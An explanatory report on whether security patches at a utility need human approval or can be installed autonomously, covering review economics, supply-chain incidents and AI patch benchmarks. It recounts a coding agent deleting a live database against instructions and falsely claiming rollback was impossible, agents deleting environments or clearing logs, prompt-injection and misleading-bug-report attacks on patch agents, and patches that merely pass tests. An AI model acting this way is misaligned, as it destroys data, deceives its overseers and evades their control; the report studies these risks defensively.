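A board that follows this advice in effect gives a standing authorisation, because it decides once, in advance, that a few short website failures are preferable to a break-in. The same guidance calls for a named executive who is accountable for AI-related risks. The argument for speed therefore counts against approving each change separately, but it leaves room for other forms of human permission.

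The guidance's conditions for automatic patching are alternatives, so easy rollback is enough on its own. That makes sense for a website, where restoring the old version ends most of the harm, but it would be a poor rule for a controller that could damage a transformer before anyone restored the old firmware. The guidance avoids this problem by focusing on internet-facing services and leaving organisations to decide, after a risk assessment, which other devices would benefit from timely patching.

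The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends buying from suppliers that test security patches adequately and deliver them separately from optional new features. A patch that changes only a few lines is less likely to break something, so it is safer to install automatically. Whether a person needs to check a patch therefore depends partly on decisions the vendor made months earlier.

Neither country's advice endorses patch agents. An organisation can accept the whole case for speed without giving an AI model control of its servers, because a rule-based deployer can install a vendor's update within the hour. Under the Australian guidance, people should supervise AI when organisations use it to find vulnerabilities or analyse logs. The NCSC's David Chismon has argued that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, as Martin reported in November.

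The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has raised a different concern. In a passage quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), it warns that faster patching could itself create operational problems if testing, change and recovery processes can't adapt safely. Past updates have disabled large numbers of machines at once, so a bank that patches faster also needs to be able to recover quickly from a bad patch.

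### When is a review worth the wait?

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Suppose a patch has passed its automated checks, and the utility can either install it now or have a person review it first. Review pays when:

**q × r × F > h × t × B + C**

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents, where q is the chance that the patch is bad, r is the share of bad patches that review catches and automated checks miss, and F is the loss from a bad patch. The right side is the expected cost of reviewing, where h is the daily chance that attackers break in through this flaw, t is the number of days that review adds, B is the loss from a breach, and C is the cost of the review itself.

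The table applies the rule to two of the utility's patches. One is a vendor's fix for the utility's 40 internet-facing servers. The other is new firmware for a make of substation controller that nobody can reach from the internet. All the numbers are invented.

| | Internet-facing servers | Isolated controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the patch is bad (q) | 1% | 2% |
| Share that only review catches (r) | 30% | 50% |
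| Loss from a bad patch (F) | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Daily chance of compromise (h) | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Delay from review (t) | 3 days | 30 days |
| Loss from a breach (B) | $1 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the review (C) | $200 | $5,000 |
| **Loss that review prevents** | **$600** | **$50,000** |
| **Expected cost of reviewing** | **$15,200** | **$11,000** |

For the servers, review costs about 25 times as much as it saves. Almost all of that cost is the $15,000 of added breach risk, so hiring a cheaper reviewer wouldn't help. A faster reviewer would help only if the review took less than about two hours. For the controllers, review saves more than four times what it costs because the daily chance of compromise is low, even though review takes a month and a breach would do 20 times as much damage.

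A higher chance of a bad patch can make review worthwhile. Suppose the flaw is in the outage map and a patch agent wrote the fix, so the utility puts the chance of a bad patch at 20% and keeps the other server figures the same. Review would then prevent an expected loss of $12,000, making it worthwhile if it takes less than about two and a third days. A three-day review would still take too long. The exposure is the same as for the vendor's patch, but the case for a human reviewer is much stronger because no one else has tried the code.

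Or suppose someone connects the controllers to the office network, and the daily chance of compromise rises to 0.1%. A 30-day review then adds $600,000 of expected breach losses, and the utility can justify only about two days of review. Ampyx Cyber argues that operators of industrial equipment can't patch within CISA's three-day deadline and should concentrate on keeping that equipment off the internet. The firm sells advice to such operators, but the arithmetic supports its argument. Removing the connection lowers h, which gives people time to review the patch properly. The scanning company Censys counted 134,000 industrial control hosts exposed to the internet, so many operators apparently haven't done this yet.

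The rule is easy to misapply. The delay t includes only the time that review adds. If the controllers have to wait 30 days for a planned outage anyway, and the review finishes in that time, t is zero and the utility pays only for the reviewer's work. Likewise, h covers only break-ins through the flaw the patch fixes, because an attacker with a stolen password gets in whether or not the patch is installed.

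The daily chance of compromise also changes over time. It may be tiny when a patch comes out and jump once a working exploit circulates, so a review that was worth starting may not be worth finishing two days later. Multiplying h by t is also an approximation, accurate only when the result is small. For a 200-day delay at 0.5% a day, multiplication gives a 100% chance of compromise, but the true figure is about 63%.

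The hardest numbers to estimate are q and r. The utility can count its past bad patches, but it may have had only a handful, and it would need to know which of them a reviewer would have stopped. Putting a price on F is also uncomfortable when a failed patch could cut power to someone's home ventilator. The rule is most useful when its two sides differ so much that rough guesses are enough, as they do for the vendor's server patch. When the two sides are close, the result isn't very reliable.

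### How much of the delay is approval?

Verizon's 43-day figure covers everything from detecting a flaw to finishing the fix, so it doesn't support the case for autonomous patching when that case treats the whole exposure window as time spent waiting for approval, as it often does. If the utility's change board met weekly and approved every request at its next meeting, a patch would wait three and a half days on average, or about 8% of the 43 days.

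KEV flaws also give managers the least reason to delay a patch, because attackers are already exploiting them. Verizon's researchers, quoted by CyberScoop, explained slow patching more plainly, saying that organisations often have too many vulnerabilities and not enough time to patch them all. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* makes a similar argument, citing Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, while the time to resolve them grew. On this account, organisations lack the people to find affected machines, test fixes, arrange restarts and follow up on failures. Software could take over much of that work without anyone giving up the right to approve a patch.

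In other cases the operator has nothing to approve. In Agarwal's two cases, both coordinated by CISA, the advisories followed the first public fixes by seven weeks for the imaging toolkit DCMTK and by 11 weeks for the substation library libIEC61850. Hospitals and utilities did not cause these delays by holding patches for review.

In the hospital case, the wait could have exposed patient records. One of DCMTK's five flaws let someone without a login read scheduling records, which show who is due for a scan and when. The fixes began appearing in the project's public code on 12 May. An attacker could have studied them there, as the Ivanti attackers probably studied that company's update, while hospitals had no warning that the changes were security fixes. Neither advisory reports any exploitation, so the delay may have done no harm in either case.

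An autonomous deployer would not have helped the hospitals much, since there was no numbered release to install. A patch agent might have detected the new code and identified it as a security fix, but the hospitals would still have had to wait for the scanner's manufacturer.

Agarwal proposes changes at other points in the chain. When a fix must become public before a release is ready, the people coordinating the disclosure could publish an interim warning that names the affected component and versions. Customers could require manufacturers by contract to disclose the components in their products, monitor them for fixes and state whether each advisory applies. Agarwal also wants every case to have a named owner and a decision date, because "waiting on vendor" doesn't settle what to do. A hospital might decide to isolate the imaging system until the patch comes. This proposal would require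 more human decisions than many organisations make now, but it could still reduce the risk sooner.

Both cases involve open-source components inside specialised equipment, where the chain from fix to customer is unusually long. The utility's laptops, by contrast, get finished updates directly from Microsoft, a deployment tool can install them overnight, and few machines need special testing. If the head of IT takes ten days to approve an update, those ten days could be most of the exposure window.

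Approval is therefore likely to make up the largest share of the delay on laptops and ordinary servers, where bad patches are usually easy to undo. It makes up a much smaller share on substation controllers, where a bad patch can do far more damage. Removing per-change approval everywhere would save the most time on laptops and servers, where people's judgement adds least, but it would also remove that judgement from the controllers to save a few days out of several months.

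The utility can check this against its own records. KBY Technologies expects boards to start asking how long a vendor's patch takes to reach the machines exposed to the internet. The total time won't show what caused a delay, so the utility also needs to record when each patch became available, when approval was requested and granted, and when installation finished. If a server patch took 20 days and 15 of them were spent waiting for the manager's approval, a standing authorisation could remove most of the delay. If approval took one day and the patch waited 19 days for testing, the utility needs more testers or better tests.

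## What can go wrong when a fleet updates itself?

The case for speed holds only if the update is sound and whatever installs it does what its owners want. A vendor can ship a faulty update to every customer at once, an attacker can take over the channel or tool that delivers updates, and a patch agent can misuse its access. Human approval by the customer would have stopped fewer of the known cases than one might expect. In some of them, a short delay or narrower permissions would have helped more.

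### A faulty update sent everywhere at once

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells Falcon, which uses a program called a sensor to monitor computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a routine update, and Windows machines that received it crashed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* puts the number at 8.5 million and reports disruption at airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare providers.

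CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the mechanism. The company updates the sensor's program code through sensor releases and its pattern-matching rules through "Rapid Response Content", which lets the company react to new attack techniques without changing the code. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a template for rules about the messages that programs on the same machine send each other. The template's definition listed 21 inputs for a rule to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

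The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position. One of two rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. To check the 21st input, which didn't exist, the sensor read past the end of the list into other memory. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows as well.

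CrowdStrike had checks, but they all missed the same fault. Its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, and the program that validated new rules was written to expect 21 inputs. The company had stress-tested the template in March and then released four rules without trouble. Because of that record and the validator's approval, it sent the July rules straight to customers. The July rules used an input that none of the four earlier releases had used, so the success of those releases was no evidence that it would work. Under ITIL's criteria, the July release would still have looked like an ideal standard change, because it had a repeatable procedure and a history of success.

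CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes settings that let customers keep chosen machines one or two versions behind the newest sensor, so that a bad release would reach only part of the fleet. Many customers thought this protected them, but the settings governed only sensor releases and had no effect on Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code. A utility that kept its control-room computers two versions behind could still have lost them along with the rest of its fleet. An organisation's approval rules therefore need to cover anything that can change how a machine behaves, whatever the vendor calls it.

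If the utility's change manager had been required to review the July update, they would probably have approved it. The update was a file of detection rules in a proprietary format, and the manager would have had no way to check its 21st field against CrowdStrike's code. The delay before approval would have helped more than the review itself. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, and machines that first connected after that were unaffected. A manager who started work at nine would have found the update already withdrawn.

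That protection depends on other customers going first, because if everyone had waited until nine, the crashes would have started then. CrowdStrike was better placed to stop the fault. The crash came as soon as a program sent the next message of the relevant type, so loading the new rules on one ordinary test machine would very likely have exposed the fault without any expert judgement.

Withdrawing the update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again before they could download a corrected file, so staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty one by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online. Technicians can go from desk to desk in an office, but repairing machines by hand at remote substations would take far longer.

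CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs, both when it builds the sensor and when the sensor runs, and it now tests every new rule. It also releases rules in stages and lets customers choose where and when to receive them, which gives customers a power of approval they previously lacked. However, a hospital that holds back new rules for a day will also start detecting the attacks they describe a day later.

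### A hijacked update

The CrowdStrike update was a mistake that became obvious within minutes. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders designed an update to pass inspection. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that built Orion from its source code. When a build started, their malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards.

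Developers who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong with it. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its own valid certificate and distributed it between March and June 2020. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers went further into only a small share of those networks, belonging to nine federal agencies and about 100 companies by the White House's count. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security firm FireEye traced a breach of its own network to Orion.

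A careful customer could reasonably have approved this update, because the file came from the vendor, the signature was valid and Orion worked normally in testing. Checking authenticity, as Souppaya and Scarfone recommend, establishes who signed a file but can't show that the signer's systems are clean. The backdoor also stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a few days' trial on a small group of machines would have revealed nothing. Even a three-month wait, far longer than anyone needed to avoid the CrowdStrike crash, would have ended well before the backdoor was discovered.

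Human approval of the patch was therefore close to useless at the customer's end. SolarWinds might have caught the swap by building the same source code on a separate system and comparing the results. Customers could still limit the damage after installation. The backdoor needed instructions from the attackers' servers, so it was of little use on an Orion server whose firewall blocked general access to the internet. Somebody had to decide on that firewall rule, but they could do so years before the bad update.

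### Attacks on management tools in 2026

An attacker who controls the tool that installs updates doesn't need to tamper with an update. N-central, a remote monitoring and management platform from the US company N-able, lets an IT department or outside contractor watch, control and patch many machines from one server. In September 2026, N-able fixed a zero-day in its software, meaning a flaw that becomes known or exploited before the vendor has a fix. *N-able issues patch for zero-day flaw* (Jones, 2026) reported that researchers had warned the company of unusual activity in a recently patched N-able environment.

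*N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the researcher Sean Bales published 33 alleged zero-days on 9 November, along with code for exploiting them, without first telling N-able about any of them. He described four ways to combine the flaws to run code on an N-central server, one of which needed no login. N-able took its hosted service offline that day and told customers with their own servers to keep them offline until they had updated them. It released a fix for seven flaws on 10 November.

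The security firm WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit the flaws overnight, but only against its own decoy servers. Another flaw then became public. *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began using it within hours and that it could give someone without a login full control of the server. N-able (2026) was still posting updates about its response on 16 November.

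None of this involved a fake patch, but whoever controls an N-central server may be able to use the platform's own functions on every machine it manages. An approval button inside the tool offers little protection, because an intruder with full control of the server can fake or bypass the approval. Approval restrains such an intruder only if something outside the tool enforces it. For example, each substation controller could refuse any file that lacks a second signature made with a key kept off the tool's server.

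The N-central fix itself did give people something to decide, because it disabled the platform's built-in remote control until a later release. A utility that relied on that function to reach unstaffed sites would have wanted to know this before installing the fix, and taking the server offline gave the staff time to make other arrangements.

Attackers also targeted other tools with similar reach. In June, they used a critical flaw in SimpleHelp, another remote management product, to install malware (Mascellino, 2026, *Critical SimpleHelp Vulnerability Exploited For Malware Delivery*). *China-Linked Hackers Exploited BeyondTrust Zero-Day to Take Over Remote Support Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on a tool that gives support staff remote access to machines. BeyondTrust's product also concentrates access in one place, although it is not a patching platform.

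In October 2026, attackers targeted ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which had access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts so that it could back them up. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised a credential inside the vendor's infrastructure, which let them pose as the backup application and skip the login that a human user would face. Reports called this a supply-chain attack on a maker of IT management software, but unlike the SolarWinds attack, it involved no malicious software update.

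Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, the China-aligned group behind that autumn's mass sign-in attempts. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, adds that the group had spent four days guessing passwords at eight organisations, with more than 151,000 failed attempts and no successes. It turned to ConnectWise the next day. In some customers' environments, the group's AI agents then altered applications' credentials so they could return later, and changed privileged roles.

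ConnectWise detected the breach on 16 October and took cloud services offline (McCallion, 2026, *ConnectWise breach*). The company said it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments, which is hard to reconcile with Decipher's account of a stolen vendor credential. Its technology chief, David Raissipour, told Haranas (2026, *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack, M365 Update And Helping Thousands*) that the company was working as fast as it could without taking shortcuts. Microsoft has not said how many customers the attackers compromised. It said most of the group's attempts across the wider campaign failed, though the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

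The customers had no patch to approve. The important human decision came earlier, when an administrator at each organisation gave the backup application access. This was in effect a standing authorisation, and it remained valid when someone else began to use it. Backup software has to read mailboxes and files, and write to them when restoring, but it has much less need to change who is an administrator. If the utility gives a deployment tool similar access, the person who approves it should ask what an intruder could do with that access, as well as what the vendor intends to do.

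### An agent that misuses its access

A rule-based deployer does harm when someone gives it a bad file or steals its access. A patch agent can also do harm by misunderstanding a request or pursuing its goal too literally. The Five Eyes agencies illustrate this with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, an update agent clears firewall logs because an insider asks it to, and in the other, an agent disables updates to protect uptime.

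In the firewall scenario, the insider hides a harmful request behind a useful one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted program to do what they couldn't do themselves. The deleted logs might have shown what the insider had done, and the record of the deletion may look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity.

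Whether approval would stop this depends on what the approver sees. A manager who receives the whole request as a single security patch for all devices may assume that deleting the logs is routine housekeeping. If the system presents the deletion as a separate action and sends it to the person responsible for the logs, that person has an obvious reason to refuse. But a program that installs patches has no need to delete firewall logs. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, which would make the deletion impossible however the request was worded.

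The uptime scenario is harder to guard against. Requiring approval for changes to update settings would stop an agent from switching updates off, but not from postponing every restart or marking awkward patches as not applicable. That is because an approval gate responds to actions, and this agent is failing to act. The utility would have to find the missing patches by checking what is installed on its machines, using a tool the agent doesn't control.

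An outsider may also be able to exploit an agent. A patch agent has to read vendor advisories, release notes and perhaps bug reports, all written by other people. The agencies warn that outside data can carry hidden instructions into a language model's prompt, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. An attacker could therefore try to influence the agent by planting text in documents the agent will read, without breaking into the server it runs on.

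Agents have already damaged production systems, though two of the better-known cases concern software development and cloud management rather than patching. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

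Lemkin had explicitly withheld authorisation, but only in an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system stopped the agent from ignoring it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. The agent's false report about the rollback is another reason not to let an agent judge whether its own actions are reversible.

The cause of the second case is disputed. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's cloud business had an outage in December 2025 after the company's coding tool, Kiro, chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected a service that customers use to track their costs, in one region of China. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had too much access and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also began requiring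 peer review for access to production systems. Both explanations can be right, because the software made a poor decision and the excessive access allowed it to cause an outage. A second person's approval might well have helped in this case, since a proposal to delete a live environment is much easier to judge than a file of detection rules.

### Shared access and shared faults

In almost all of these cases, a single vendor, management server, backup application or agent could change a large number of machines or accounts. Nobody can patch 3,000 laptops without such access, but the damage from one error or stolen credential depends on how far that access reaches. The Replit agent reached one database, while CrowdStrike's update could reach every customer's Windows machines that had a recent sensor and were online during those 78 minutes.

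The machines were also alike. Machines that run identical software share its faults, so they tend to fail together, which engineers call correlated failure. The CrowdStrike outage did not affect Macs or Linux machines because the faulty rules were for Windows.

Correlated failures can take much longer to repair than independent ones, even when the average number of failures is the same. Suppose the utility expects a patch to break 1% of its 3,000 laptops. If each laptop fails independently, about 30 will break, and the number will almost always fall between 15 and 45. Suppose instead that the patch has a 1% chance of a shared fault that breaks all 3,000, and otherwise breaks none. The average is still 30. At half an hour per repair, ten technicians can fix 30 laptops in an hour and a half, but 3,000 would take them about four working weeks.

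The loss from a bad patch can grow faster than the number of machines it hits. A helpdesk with a few dozen spare laptops cannot replace thousands. Outside help also becomes scarce when other organisations run the same software, because their engineers are busy with the same fault. A hospital that would normally send patients elsewhere may find that the neighbouring hospital's computers are down too.

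Approving each change does little to stop machines failing together, because one approval releases the same file to every machine. It may even falsely reassure an approver who thinks of the patch as 3,000 small risks instead of one large one. Using different software on different machines would help, and the variety among the utility's substation controllers already gives it some protection. But every extra product needs its own patches, tests and trained staff, so few organisations would choose to run five kinds of laptop for safety. It is more practical to keep a few essential machines on a different product, or to avoid updating every machine at once.

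### Slow patching fails too

Supporters of autonomous patching can reply that manual patching also has a bad record. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in supported versions 59 days earlier. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The infected NHS organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

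WannaCry was also a correlated failure, but it happened because machines had not been updated. Thousands of them shared an old flaw, rather than a new one as in the CrowdStrike outage. An attacker may therefore cause a mass outage, at a time of their choosing, in an organisation that patches slowly to avoid one.

People working by hand can also break many machines at once. In February 2017 an authorized Amazon engineer, following an established procedure, entered a command to remove a few servers from the company's S3 storage service. The engineer mistyped an input, and the command removed far more servers than intended, taking down many websites for several hours.

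The reply shows that manual patching isn't a safe default, which should worry anyone who wants a committee to approve every server update. It doesn't show that any person or program should be able to change a whole fleet in one step. An organisation can install a patch within hours of its release and still prevent a single command from reaching every machine at once, for instance through a staged rollout. After the S3 outage, Amazon changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take part of the service below the minimum it needed to run. Such a limit works regardless of who issues the command, so it would also restrain a patch agent, as long as the agent can't edit the limit.

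## Can automated checks or human reviewers tell a good patch from a bad one?

Limiting how fast a patch spreads reduces the damage if the patch is bad, but rejecting it before any machine receives it prevents that damage. This requires knowing whether the patch removes the flaw, whether the software still does everything else it did before, and whether the patch suits this particular fleet. Automated checks go a long way towards answering the first two questions but help little with the third, which is where human reviewers have most to add. There is less evidence than approval policies tend to assume that reviewers catch what the tests miss on the first two.

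### What a passing check shows

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code is valid enough to build | Everything about how the program behaves |
| Regression tests | Functions that somebody wrote a test for still work | Functions that nobody tested |
| Replaying the exploit | One known attack no longer works | Other ways to reach the same flaw |
| Fuzzing | A large number of machine-generated inputs caused no crash | Wrong answers that cause no crash |
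| Differential testing | Two versions gave the same results on the same harmless inputs | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Formal proof | The code meets a written specification in every case it covers | Mistakes in the specification, and whatever it leaves out |

Regression tests protect only the behavior that somebody thought to test. If the utility's outage map has no test for the page that lists homes with medical equipment, a patch can break that page and still pass every test.

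Replaying the exploit is the most direct check on the flaw itself, but a poor fix can easily pass it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. A compiler translates each Ruby program into simpler instructions, and a second program, the virtual machine, carries them out. When a function receives 15 or more values, the compiler should pack them into a list. In one unusual case it miscounted and passed 15 loose values. The virtual machine then treated one of them as the address of a list and read memory outside the permitted area.

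The developers corrected the miscount in the compiler. An AI agent left the miscount in place and added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first value was a list. The known attack stopped working, so the patch passed. But other routines in the virtual machine had no such check and could still read the wrong memory. And if the first value was a list, the virtual machine treated it as the entire set of values and calculated a wrong answer without reporting an error.

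Fuzzing might have found the unguarded routines, and differential testing might have found the wrong answers. Meta (2025) uses both in AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for AI-written patches. Differential testing still requires some judgement, because every fix changes the program's behaviour and somebody must decide which changes are intended.

A formal proof covers every input instead of a sample, but only for the property someone specified. If the agent had added its check to every routine in the virtual machine, a proof that mruby never reads outside its own memory could succeed even though Ruby programs still got wrong answers. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, since it correctly checked new rules against an incorrect definition.

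Tests can also reject good patches. Some tests in *PatchEval* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, were tied too closely to one fix and failed patches that solved the problem another way. The project released corrected tests for 230 vulnerabilities in July 2026. An operator whose own tests had the same fault could reject a working patch and leave machines exposed.

### How good are AI-written patches?

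In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the largest competition yet in automated patching. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The systems searched real open-source software, much of it used in critical infrastructure or healthcare, that contained 63 known flaws. The organisers had planted most of the flaws so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43.

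The organisers tested each patch against attack inputs from all seven teams, which is a stricter test than replaying one exploit. But the scoring favoured speed. A submission lost up to half its points if it came late, while a team that was right only half the time lost 6% of its score on that project. Those incentives suit a contest that wants ambitious systems, but a 6% penalty understates the harm to a utility if half its patches were wrong.

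Experts then read the patches by hand and found that 16% of those from Team Atlanta's winning system were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The figure was 38% for Claude Code, which the researchers ran on the same flaws.

Newer models do better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a second test on the same 63 flaws, with ten combinations of coding tool and model as of February 2026. Each agent got up to three attempts per flaw and saw the error messages after a failure. The best combinations fixed about 45 of the flaws correctly, or 71%, compared with 33 for Claude Code the year before. Even with the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

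The team reviewed all 630 results by hand and found 145 of these wrong but passing patches. The most common fault, a change to the program's normal behaviour, appeared in 55 cases. For example, several agents added a correct safety check but also made the function stop early and skip the rest of its work. In 38 cases the agent treated the symptom, such as by enlarging a buffer instead of correcting the calculation that made it overflow. In 28 the new check was too weak. Other agents, working on the network tool Wireshark, left the code relying on a length that the attacker supplies. In four cases the reviewers couldn't agree on whether the patch was wrong.

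Comparing several patches can help a model pick a good one. When Team Atlanta had a model choose among passing patches from different agents, its choices were at least as good overall as the best single agent's patches. Three candidates were enough, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on a harder set of 213 tasks in C and C++. They chose only flaws whose real fix is somewhere other than where the program crashes, as in the mruby case. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes. Nobody has published a fix for the utility's outage map, so an agent can't remember one.

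In tests by Shen and colleagues, the top three agents stopped the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried further attack inputs, and to about half when the patches also had to preserve normal behaviour. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and larger budgets didn't change that. The researchers picked these flaws to expose shortcuts, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary batch. But the drop from 97% to about half came entirely from checking the same patches more strictly, so an operator needs to know how a vendor measured a success rate before relying on it.

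### The 46% figure

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password manager company 1Password, reports less encouraging results. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six recently disclosed flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome, that each needed fixes in several places. They varied the tools available and the accuracy of the instructions, collected 6,480 patches, and excluded 400 where the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

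Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% removed the flaw without changing anything else. Another 20.1% removed it but had side effects, such as rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The success rate is 46% if patches with side effects are counted. The other 53.9% failed. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 49.3% left at least one route for the attack, 2.3% added a new flaw, and 2.2% did both.

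More than a third of the successful patches were also fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often blocked certain characters from reaching an unsafe component when the proper fix was to replace the component. *Off-by-1 Labs*, the page of 1Password's research unit, reports that 17% of fixes were robust.

The models produced clean patches 31% of the time when given correct information about the flaw and the fix, but only 15% of the time when given wrong information. A mistaken diagnosis in the utility's ticketing system could therefore halve an agent's chance of fixing the outage map.

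These numbers have their own problems. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is a polemic, but it draws on weaknesses the researchers recorded in their own paper. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and their grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The answer key for the Linux flaw was the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained a bug that the maintainers corrected in the next change. Of 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 reproduced the bug, and the graders caught 24 of those. The study also had no human programmers for comparison, and the maintainers' first fix would itself have failed strict grading.

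The 26% figure is a poor estimate of how often current AI writes a good patch, because the tasks were unusually hard, newer models have replaced both of those tested, and 1Password has since acknowledged that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. The grading failure may be the more useful result for anyone running a fleet. An AI model reviewing a patch written by a similar model may miss the same flaws, so its approval shouldn't count as an independent check.

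### What the leading laboratories report

In September 2026, Google launched its Fairwind programme, which gives governments, infrastructure operators and other approved organisations early access to its security models. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reports more than 650 partners. The programme combines Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, with CodeMender, a system that writes and checks fixes. Flynn says defenders can now generate "verified, deployment-ready patches in minutes".

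Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the model had a first-attempt score of 47.2% on CWE-bench, an outside test of patching. That was close to the best at the time. Collinear AI, which runs the test, reported a top score of 47% at launch, and 18 of the 100 tasks were still unsolved by any model. Google also says the model produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome as the best larger commercial models, but that ratio doesn't show what share of its patches were correct.

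Scores have risen quickly since. Google DeepMind now lists 71.0% on CWE-bench for Gemini 4 Carbon, 68.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 67.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the second version of the test, Gemini 4 Neon scores 70.7% and GPT-6.2 Sol 66.0%. The best models still fail about three tasks in ten on their first attempt. Results on other benchmarks vary with the flaws and the checks used. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of tasks on a benchmark that replays a single exploit, and 83.9% on *PatchEval*'s corrected tests.

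An organisation can discard patches that fail its checks, so whether it can use the rest depends on how many bad ones pass, rather than on the first-attempt score. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a CodeMender component that uses a language model to compare the old and new code and look for regressions. Google has also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for finding bugs in open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the system tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. Google engineers then personally review every proposed patch before the maintainers see it.

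Kilian and Ingram call that review a temporary measure for the trial period. Still, Google has its own engineers read patches that its software has already verified, which suggests that it does not yet rely on the software's checks alone. Google was also cautious about customers' systems. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that the July preview was for testing and evaluation, not production use.

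Reviewed patches of this kind reach real software. In the six months to October 2025, Google DeepMind contributed 72 CodeMender fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes patches that the company's models generated for critical flaws in major browsers, the FreeBSD operating system and the Linux kernel. A substation controller may well run AI-written code supplied by its vendor, even if the utility never chose to use a patch agent.

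### Patches that pass the tests and add a flaw

An AI-written patch can fix one problem and unintentionally create another. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) examined the security of AI-written fixes for more than 20,000 GitHub issues. An earlier version of the study, *Are LLM Patches Secure*, found that Llama 3.3, working without an agent's tools, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so that ratio is out of date, but such flaws still get through because regression tests confirm that a program does what it should, and few of them check for things it should be unable to do.

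Attackers can use bug reports to get vulnerable patches past automated tests. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents bug reports containing misleading suggestions. Some agents produced patches that fixed the reported bug and passed every test but contained a new vulnerability. With one combination of agent and model, the attack worked about 41% of the time for a type of flaw that exposes sensitive information.

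A patch agent for the outage map would read customer reports, so it would be open to the same trick. More tests of the map's features wouldn't help much. The utility would do better to scan the changed lines for known kinds of weakness and have a person ask why a fix for a broken map legend also writes a log file to a public folder.

### Can people do better?

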